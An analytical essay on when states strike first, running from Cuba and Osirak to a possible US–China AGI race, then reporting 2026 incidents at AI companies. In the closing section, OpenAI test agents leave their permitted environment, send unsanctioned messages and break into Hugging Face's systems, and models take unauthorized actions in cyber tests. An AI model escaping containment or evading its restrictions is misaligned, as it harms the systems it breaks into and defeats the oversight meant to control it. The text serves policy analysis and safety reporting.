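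The advisers to his successor, Lyndon Johnson, were less alarmed. A State Department planning paper of April 1964 said that the Chinese threat was too small to justify actions with "great political costs or high military risks". It added that even a successful strike might not stop China for long, because nobody could be certain of finding all the production sites. Two officials also worried that other states might copy the attack. Egypt, for example, might bomb Israel's nuclear facilities. In September Johnson approved a recommendation against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, which left open joint action with Moscow. The Soviet ambassador again showed no interest, and China tested a bomb on 16 October. RAND thinks the lack of Soviet cooperation was the greatest obstacle. But the officials had also concluded that L was modest and e was low, so the case for a strike was already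 weak before they considered the political consequences.

Israel faced a more distant threat from Iraq's Osirak reactor and attacked it anyway. In 1979 Israeli intelligence estimated that Iraq could test a crude nuclear device by 1985. Opponents of a raid feared that the United States would cut off its aid, that the Arab states would unite against Israel, and that the Soviet Union might use the precedent to attack Israel's own nuclear sites. Ariel Sharon, then a minister, answered that the world had reacted mildly to Iran's failed bombing of the reactor in September 1980. The cabinet approved the raid 10 to 6 that October.

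Two deadlines added pressure. Israeli leaders expected the reactor to be running by July 1981, after which bombing it could spread radioactive fallout over Iraqi civilians. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also thought he might lose the coming election to a party that would not attack. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June. The United States condemned the raid and briefly suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft, a much smaller penalty than the opponents had feared. The military benefit was also smaller than it first looked, because Iraq went on to build a larger and better hidden programme. RAND doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb overall.

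The attacks on Iran are the most recent case and the hardest to judge. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it was accumulating highly enriched uranium. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. A ceasefire followed within days of the American strikes, but it did not last. Geo News' *How US-Israel war on Iran unfolded* (2026) dates the start of a second, much larger war to 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched coordinated strikes across the country. The fighting soon spread to Lebanon, the Gulf and Yemen, and disrupted the Strait of Hormuz.

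*No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) reports that by mid-June the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That month the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum. Under the draft described in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that by 9 July American forces had carried out two rounds of strikes in retaliation for Iranian attacks on merchant ships.

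Two campaigns in less than a year were meant to settle the dispute over Iran's uranium, but it continued into the autumn. On 11 November, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026) quoted Iran's security chief as refusing to let any of the uranium go abroad. Ten days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over the stockpile.

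The American and Israeli governments attacked despite whatever drawbacks they expected. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) describes President Donald Trump turning towards diplomacy after his party's heavy losses in the November midterm elections. The attack may have contributed to those losses, but voters may have had many other reasons for deserting the party.

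### Comparing the seven cases

| Case | How sure the warning was | Options | Costs leaders named at the time | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Cuba, 1962 | Certain that the missiles were there; Soviet attack unlikely | Wait, negotiate, blockade, air strike, invade | Looking like Japan in 1941; loss of allies; nuclear war | Blockade | Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in exchange for concessions |
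| United States and China, 1963–64 | Near-certain that China would test a bomb; disagreement over the danger | Accept it, strike alone, act with Moscow | Political costs; a precedent for others | No strike | China tested a bomb but kept a small arsenal |
| Israel and Egypt, 1967 | Troops in Sinai and straits closed; Egypt's intentions unclear | Negotiate, mobilise, absorb an attack, strike | American anger, as in 1956 | Strike, once American opposition softened | Quick victory; loss of French arms and Soviet-bloc relations |
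| Israel, Egypt and Syria, 1973 | 99%, according to the source; one intelligence chief doubtful | Mobilise, or also strike first | Loss of American support; blame for starting the war | Mobilisation without a strike | Costly war; American airlift after a week |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Bomb possible by 1985 | Negotiate, deter, bomb the reactor | Loss of American aid; Arab unity; precedent | Air strike | Mild American penalty; larger, hidden Iraqi programme |
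| United States, Israel and Syria, 2007 | High confidence in a reactor, low in a weapons programme | Diplomacy, covert raid, air strike | Known mainly from later accounts: blowback, war with Syria | United States declined; Israel struck | No Syrian retaliation |
| United States, Israel and Iran, 2025–26 | Large uranium stockpile; no decision to build a bomb, according to US agencies in March 2025 | Negotiate, sanctions, air strikes | Internal records still closed | Both attacked, twice | Regional war; uranium still in dispute |

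The certainty of a warning was a poor predictor of whether these governments acted. Israel had the best warning in 1973 and did not strike, but it bombed Osirak when the danger was still years away. This fits the earlier point that clearer evidence raises p but does not necessarily change C or e.

Leaders sometimes attacked despite worrying about how an ally would react. Israel's cabinet argued about American anger in both 1967 and 1980 and then voted to attack. Both times it had come to believe that the American reaction would be tolerable. In 1973 it believed the opposite and did not strike first. For Israel at least, the expected reaction of one ally seems to explain more than any general reluctance to be the aggressor.

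American decisions fit this pattern less well, because it is easy to reject an attack as wrong when it would probably fail. In 1962 and 1964 the generals could not promise to destroy all the necessary targets, and in 2007 the president was unsure what the reactor was for.

Every government that held back from a strike still responded to the warning in some way. Israel called up its reserves, Kennedy blockaded Cuba, his and Johnson's officials approached Moscow about the Chinese programme, and Bush proposed to go to the United Nations. Counting only attacks as responses would make the gap between warning and response look much larger than it was. But some of these steps achieved very little, and neither approach to Moscow slowed the Chinese programme.

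### Reasons recorded at the time and reasons given later

The evidence for these motives varies widely in quality. The minutes from Israel in 1973, the recordings for Cuba and the memoranda for China were all made before the results were known. RAND's accounts of 1967 and 1981 draw largely on later histories that quote some of the participants. Public accounts of the Syrian case rely heavily on memoirs and interviews by people who had a reputation to protect. Arms Control Wonk contrasts Cheney's memoir, which makes the case for a strike, with other participants' recollection that Hayden had stressed his low confidence before Cheney spoke. The Jewish Chronicle, summarising Abrams, even calls the evidence of a weapons programme irrefutable.

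Memoirs can misstate who had moral objections and when. In one of the best-known stories of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy passed a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. RAND repeats the story, but Tierney traces it to later books, including one published under Kennedy's name, and points out that nobody has found the note. Kennedy's memoir places it on a day when recordings show him arguing for an invasion. He did object on moral grounds, but two days later than the memoir says.

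Contemporary records can also mislead, because officials plan what to tell the public. On 22 October 1962 Robert Kennedy suggested saying that the government had not considered air strikes because it could not carry out a Pearl Harbor kind of operation. The government would then not have to explain why the strikes were impractical. The secretary of state suggested saying that the strikes were "not done", which was more accurate. Historians who had only the public explanation would conclude that reputation mattered more, and doubts about whether the strikes were practical mattered less, than the recordings suggest.

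Even a secret memorandum may be an incomplete record of what a government was planning. In September 1964 a White House aide, Robert Komer, noted that a senior CIA official had raised the idea of a strike on China several times and been told to "keep his mouth shut". Komer wondered whether somebody was secretly planning one. If so, he wrote, the best cover might be to spread the word that the government had decided against it.

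### What the cases leave out

Historians find cases like these because a government attacked or because officials left a record of thinking about it. They don't write about cases where an adviser thought of a strike but dropped the idea after deciding that allies would never accept it. Yet the drawbacks of moving first would have the strongest effect in those cases.

Suppose governments receive 100 serious warnings. In 80 cases, advisers assume an attack would be unacceptable and never propose one. In the other 20, they discuss attacking, and 10 of those cases end in an attack. A historian who studied only those 20 cases would conclude that governments attack half the time, when the true figure is 10%. But the lack of a proposal in the other 80 would not prove that the likely consequences of an attack deterred the advisers. Some may have thought the threat was not worth a war.

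The set is narrow in other ways too. In every case the potential attacker was the United States or Israel, close allies with unusually strong air forces. Five of the seven cases concern nuclear missiles or programmes that might produce nuclear weapons, and the other two, in 1967 and 1973, were conventional crises. Neither country was deciding whether to attack a great power that could retaliate in kind, though a strike on Cuba might have led to war with the Soviet Union.

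### What would settle how much each cost weighed

The most useful evidence would show what a leader would have done if one reason not to strike had been removed. Elazar nearly set up such a test when he suggested waiting to see whether the Americans would confirm the attack by noon. If Kissinger had then told Meir to go ahead, her response would have shown whether concern about American support was all that held her back. For Cuba, there is no evidence of what Kennedy would have done if Taylor had promised that a surprise attack would destroy every missile. If Kennedy had still refused, that would show that concern about reputation was enough to stop him, as Tierney believes.

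Researchers could check Bush's own explanation of his decision on Syria against minutes of the June 2007 meeting. If he told his advisers that he would bomb the reactor once Hayden found a weapons programme, then doubt about the warning was decisive and the expected blowback was secondary. If he said he would not bomb it even then, the expected blowback was decisive. Records of the internal debates before June 2025 and February 2026 would show whether American and Israeli leaders expected a regional war and accepted it, or thought the consequences would be minor.

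Even better records of famous crises would leave out the warnings that led to no discussion, so researchers would have to start from the warnings themselves. They could collect every intelligence estimate over several decades that told a government a rival was about to gain a dangerous weapon, then find out what the government did, if anything. By comparing cases where the warnings were similarly certain and the targets about equally easy to destroy, they could see how much more often governments acted when their allies approved.

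## Whether a state would act first against a rival's AI project

None of those seven decisions was about attacking a nuclear-armed great power on its own territory. The United States or China might have to consider such an attack if it believed the other was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Neither government is publicly known to have faced that decision yet. The evidence about what they would do comes from the theory of preventive war, game models, exercises using invented crises, and a public argument in 2026 about bombing data centres.

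### What makes a preventive attack likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory of preventive war to AGI. The two RAND researchers leave the technical forecasts to others and ask what rapid progress would do to relations between states. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables they think matter most:

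- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

These correspond closely to the terms of the decision rule. The expected shift in power and the expected conflict together determine p and L, the effectiveness of the measures is e, and their cost is C. The researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

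Burdette and Demelash drew on three scenarios for how these pressures might lead to war, and concluded that war is unlikely. They also concluded that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This fits poorly with MAIM, in which the states that are behind are supposed to do most of the sabotage.

The decision rule suggests one reason why a monopolist might be more likely to attack. Suppose a war would do 150 units of harm to either side. A state that is behind might lose 1,000 units if its rival came to dominate it, but think this only 30% likely and expect an attack to avert only 30% of the loss. Attacking is then worth 90, less than the harm from war, so the state holds back. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and can use it to plan the attack. It might lose only 500 units if a rival caught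 up, but it might therefore think this 60% likely and expect to avert 60% of the loss. Attacking is then worth 180, more than the harm from war, so the state attacks.

The closest historical case suggests that a state would not act first, since the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and let it end without a war. A state with a monopoly can also try to stay ahead of its rivals rather than attack them. So the finding about monopolies is best read as comparing two unlikely events.

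The finding is also about war, while Delaney's 60% estimate for Chinese attacks on an American project includes covert sabotage that might never lead to war. The finding and the estimate could therefore both be right.

### How visible a rival's progress is

A government that wants to stop a rival just before it succeeds has to recognise that moment. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition between two states into four phases. In the first, both are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to achieve it, in the third only one has it, and in the fourth both do. The second phase is the last chance to prevent a rival from getting AGI, but Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither distinct nor observable.

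Intentions are hard to read too. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution went further, telling a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI at all (Chan 2026). If he is right, an American attack to stop a Chinese AGI project could repeat the mistake of 2003, although a Chinese company might still build AGI even if that was not its government's aim.

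The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody can tell how far a rival has got. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. But in the next chapter, Miles Brundage argues that the current pace of competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security.

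Kreps's case for transparency is much stronger than her case for speed. In Debs and Monteiro's game, peace depends on a high enough chance of detecting a rival that arms. A faster race would give a frightened government less time to attack on suspicion, but also less time to find out that its suspicion was wrong.

Transparency has been hard to arrange before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests was the number of inspections allowed on Soviet soil each year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept at most three. That summer they settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and both kept testing underground.

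Training an AI model is more like testing underground, since outsiders can see the building but not what the model has learned. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This might calm fears about weapons, but it would do less to calm a rival's fears about a civilian laboratory's general-purpose model.

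### Whether the damage would last

The value of a delay depends on how far apart the two sides are. The research group Epoch AI estimates that American frontier models lead China's by a matter of months, which makes even a short delay look valuable to whoever is behind.

But the other side can retaliate. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and an attack on its data centres sets it back nine months. The attacker is now three months ahead. If the victim then sets the attacker back nine months in the same way, the original leader is again six months ahead, and both have lost a lot of expensive hardware. The attack changes who is ahead only if something prevents the victim from retaliating in kind, and neither the United States nor China could count on that.

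States can also make their projects harder to stop. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack on a few sites could not end a project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and propose making resilience the centre of American policy. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however AGI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

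In the decision rule, resilience lowers e for a rival that is considering an attack. It also lowers L for the resilient state, which has less to fear from a rival's success and so less reason to attack first. Mazarr likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. But resilience would weaken MAIM, which needs data centres that rivals can damage.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state could also avert an attack by threatening to retaliate or by offering rewards such as shared technology. He thinks threats will be least convincing against sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, because the victim may never learn who was responsible.

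### How large the advantage would be

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the same volume that AGI would not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons would be extremely complicated, and nobody could test it in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. Fearon expects attempts at perfect missile defence to fail for similar reasons. If he is right, a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

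Fearon's argument lowers L, because a state that falls behind keeps its nuclear deterrent and so has less to lose by waiting instead of launching a preventive attack. It also keeps C high, because a state that is ahead keeps its deterrent too, so attacking it remains extremely dangerous.

Stokes doubts that AGI would bring dominance, for a more ordinary reason. A state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. Clark reads Burdette and Demelash similarly. If advanced AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. It has more reason to attack if AI systems start improving themselves and the military balance changes within months.

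Leaders act on what they believe, though, and Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is impossible. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in July: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." This is close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Mazarr may still be right that leaders do not think in MAIM's terms, because a president can believe the winner takes everything and conclude only that his own country should build faster.

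Whether leaders see conflict as inevitable is the hardest of the four variables to judge. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The step is modest, but leaders who thought war was certain would have little reason to take it.

### When racing is the better choice

Building faster is also a way of acting on a warning about a rival, and it is much safer than attacking. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when it pays. In their model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model uses four quantities:

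- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of catastrophic risks, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x if it accelerates, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Against that it has to set c. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when:

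**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

In this example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table gives one country's payoffs for two values of c.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

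When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 at the baseline pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 30, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do so, because it gets 60 rather than the 54 it would get by accelerating. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because it gets 30 rather than the 6 it would get by holding back.

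With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile only if the country is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. This threshold is the left side of the condition divided by c, here 24 ÷ 30. If c were 100, the threshold would fall to 24%. A warning that convinces both governments of the danger therefore makes restraint easier, even if they trust each other no more than before.

A warning that AGI is near has a less predictable effect. In another version of the model the countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Let n be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, and h the amount by which a round of steady development pays better than accelerating alone. Steady development by both countries is then stable if:

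**((1 − n) ÷ n) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < h**

With c at 10, the second bracket is 14, so h has to be more than about 1.6 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and more than 14 if the chance is 50%. News that AGI is close therefore makes restraint less stable when leaders think the prize outweighs the danger. With c at 30, the bracket is −6, and the same news makes restraint more stable. A government that tells its rival AGI is near, without convincing it that haste is dangerous, may speed the rival up.

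Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. Real countries differ in what they would gain from AGI and in how dangerous they think it is, and they can watch each other before choosing. Most importantly for the question of attack, neither country in the model can do anything to the other's project.

### When sabotage is the better choice

Root (2026), another RAND author, included that option in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and got a different answer. He also starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation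 appear only when he includes the cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

The outcome of a game like this depends heavily on how much the saboteur loses by acting. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Root's, that each country gets 10 if neither interferes. Sabotage takes 4 from the victim and brings the saboteur a strategic benefit of 3, less 1 for money and risk. Each country then gains 2 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 8. If the political consequences of moving first, such as angry allies and a loss of legitimacy, raised the saboteur's loss from 1 to 4, each country would be worse off by sabotaging, and both would keep their 10.

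Root therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than their results suggest. Each finds that a country acting in its own interest will leave both countries worse off, and that a danger large enough to threaten both could change this. A real government's choice between the two harmful options would depend on what it expects to get away with. Racing is legal and popular, and a government can do it openly.

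### What people advise in an exercise

RAND has also tested such a warning on people, in its "Day After" exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants first received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support after its system crossed a performance threshold that the company said represented AGI.

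The participants focused on helping the US government understand frontier AI at home and abroad and build the capacity to do so. They also wanted a framework for the government to work with the companies. The warning seemed very good, with a budget, a deadline and a named rival, but the advice that RAND highlights is mostly about learning more. This fits the argument for waiting, since a 12-month deadline leaves time to check whether the reports are true. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that people in a government without AI expertise cannot do much else.

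An exercise could test how much belief in a first-mover advantage changes the advice groups give. The organisers would give every group the same intelligence about the Chinese programme. They would tell half the groups that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead for decades, and the other half that its rival would catch up within a year. If the first half recommended sabotage much more often, the result would support Burdette and Demelash's argument. It would still be weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because they would have to live with the consequences.

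### The argument over bombing data centres

Stokes brought the question of attack into public debate in August 2026 with a report on what the United States should do if China makes a surprise breakthrough and is about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also discussed air strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before China has AGI.

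Headlines fairly reported that Stokes was urging the government to consider strikes, but some readers will have thought he favoured them. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. In his summary, he recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. At an event the following week, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

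William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, answered that any strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also made the usual legal objection to preventive strikes, calling it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres because of how China might or might not use them in the future.

The two men disagree more about planning an attack than about carrying one out. Stokes's position has some support, because studying an attack can persuade a government not to launch it. The American officials who studied a strike on China's nuclear programme in 1964 found that it would achieve little and advised against it. A government that has never studied the question might do worse in a crisis, when the most alarming report gets the most attention.

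But other governments notice the planning. *鲁莽至极* ("Reckless in the Extreme", 2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, conceded that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere by itself. A state can therefore suffer some of the damage to its reputation that attacking first would bring before anybody has decided to attack. A Chinese official who reads Stokes also has a new reason to disperse and harden data centres, which would make strikes less effective. The official may also conclude that conflict is inevitable, which is the fourth of Burdette and Demelash's variables.

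### Data centres in other countries

Companies also build data centres abroad, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these may draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The bombing showed that a government will attack an American company's computers on another state's territory, but Iran was already at war with the United States, so this was not a preventive attack on an AI project.

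A preventive attack on a rival's AI site is less likely to start a nuclear war if the site is in a third country rather than the rival's homeland. But it violates the sovereignty of a country that may have no quarrel with the attacker. If a Chinese company were training a dangerous model in a South-East Asian country that also lets American ships use its ports, and the United States bombed the site, it might lose access to the ports and frighten every other state that hosts foreign data centres.

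It could also ask the host government to intervene, which would be a much better option. The host can send inspectors or cut off the electricity, and nobody could call that an act of war. The request might fail if the host depends on Chinese investment, or if American officials cannot show it their evidence. Even so, a worried government would have a third party to persuade, which it would not have if the data centre were in China.

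### Accusations over copied models

Some public warnings about rival projects concern copying. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but both companies' terms of service restrict using it to build a competitor.

Congress has considered the broader accusation of theft. Chan's testimony in April was for a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". A month later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies had only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument, but the argument could still be correct.

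Publicly accusing a company is a mild response. It warns customers and gives governments something to cite, but it does not take away the company's computers or its access to American models.

The value of doing more to stop distillation depends on how much of China's progress it explains. If it explains most of that progress, American companies could slow their rivals considerably by detecting and blocking the accounts used for it, and nobody would need to consider sabotage. If it explains only a little, blocking would still be worth doing but would change little. Good evidence that a rival is copying therefore does not show how much stopping the copying would slow that rival.

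American officials would also have some trouble presenting copying as an outrage that justifies coercion. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and he thinks China's record of taking American technology would justify this. The two governments may come to regard each other's theft as normal, as they largely do with espionage.

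Copying could even make an attack less likely. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that can copy the winner gains more from coming second, so B rises. If B goes from 20 to 70 in the example, the left side of the condition falls from 24 to 9. That is less than the lower value of c, so it is no longer true that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that expects to copy AGI within months also has much less reason to bomb the data centre that produces it. Every successful copy shortens the leader's monopoly, but the leader will usually find it easier to cut off its rivals' access than to attack them.

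## Whether an AI company will stop alone when its own models alarm it

A company worried about its model can stop training it, but its competitors may carry on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide how far to slow down after their own models alarmed them.

### Almost eight weeks of missed signs

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their permitted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

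In late May, a team inside OpenAI had already noticed that an agent, a model that works through a task by itself, was exchanging messages it was not supposed to send and had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into a fault that this kind of activity had caused. The leaders who handled the investigation did not know about the messages or what they meant. Staff repaired the fault, and testing resumed.

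Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July.

In Grønning and Stenslie's terms, this was mostly a Type A failure. Some staff saw signs of danger, but nobody who could have stopped the tests received a warning and understood it, so these weeks are poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done with a clear warning. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it has since written clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

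OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. A company can save money by monitoring its models less closely, but it will then have fewer alarming results to act on.

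By September OpenAI was monitoring its agents much more closely. When another agent got round its restrictions that month, the software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training"), a Chinese newspaper report. When warnings arrive that quickly, a company can no longer explain inaction by saying its leaders did not know.

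### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's first public step concerned a different model, the upcoming Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted on its own test results before it was sure of the rating, which it confirmed on 1 September.

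On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on products for customers, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

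OpenAI's explanation was ambiguous. In writing, it cited both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its reason for stopping matters for judging how willing it was to stop. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure over the break-in, which Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described as early as 24 July, but it could have kept Astra's test results quiet. Because both reasons were present, outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough to make OpenAI stop.

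OpenAI said that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, which would not include the value of the delayed research. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, wrote that the extra monitoring used a substantial amount of computing power, and expected that the stock market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly listed.

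In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios he thought the effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. Several senior people in safety and ethics had already gone. If Freedman is right, OpenAI would also have lost researchers by carrying on, so it gave up less by pausing than it seemed to. But he doubted how long such efforts would last, given market pressures and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* likewise called commercial pressure the real test.

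The slowdown did not last long enough to provide that test. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, though it still held back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical" and judged the company's own safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

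### Anthropic's reply

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic could be right, because if safeguards have already removed most of the danger, a pause adds little and e in the decision rule is close to zero. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute had recently documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

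On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after all. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Most of the training had resumed before Anthropic announced the pause. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a while. The transfers began in April, before the incidents became public.

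The weeks of paused training probably included 14 August. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic had paused some kinds of training rather than all work on its most capable models. But Anthropic told the public about its pause only after OpenAI had received some praise for pausing. We would expect this if companies fear looking weak by pausing first, although Anthropic may have been waiting to finish its own account of the incidents.

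Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the two companies now seemed to be competing over who took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to happen "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but objected that they were ad hoc and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

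### A second pause and a cancelled model

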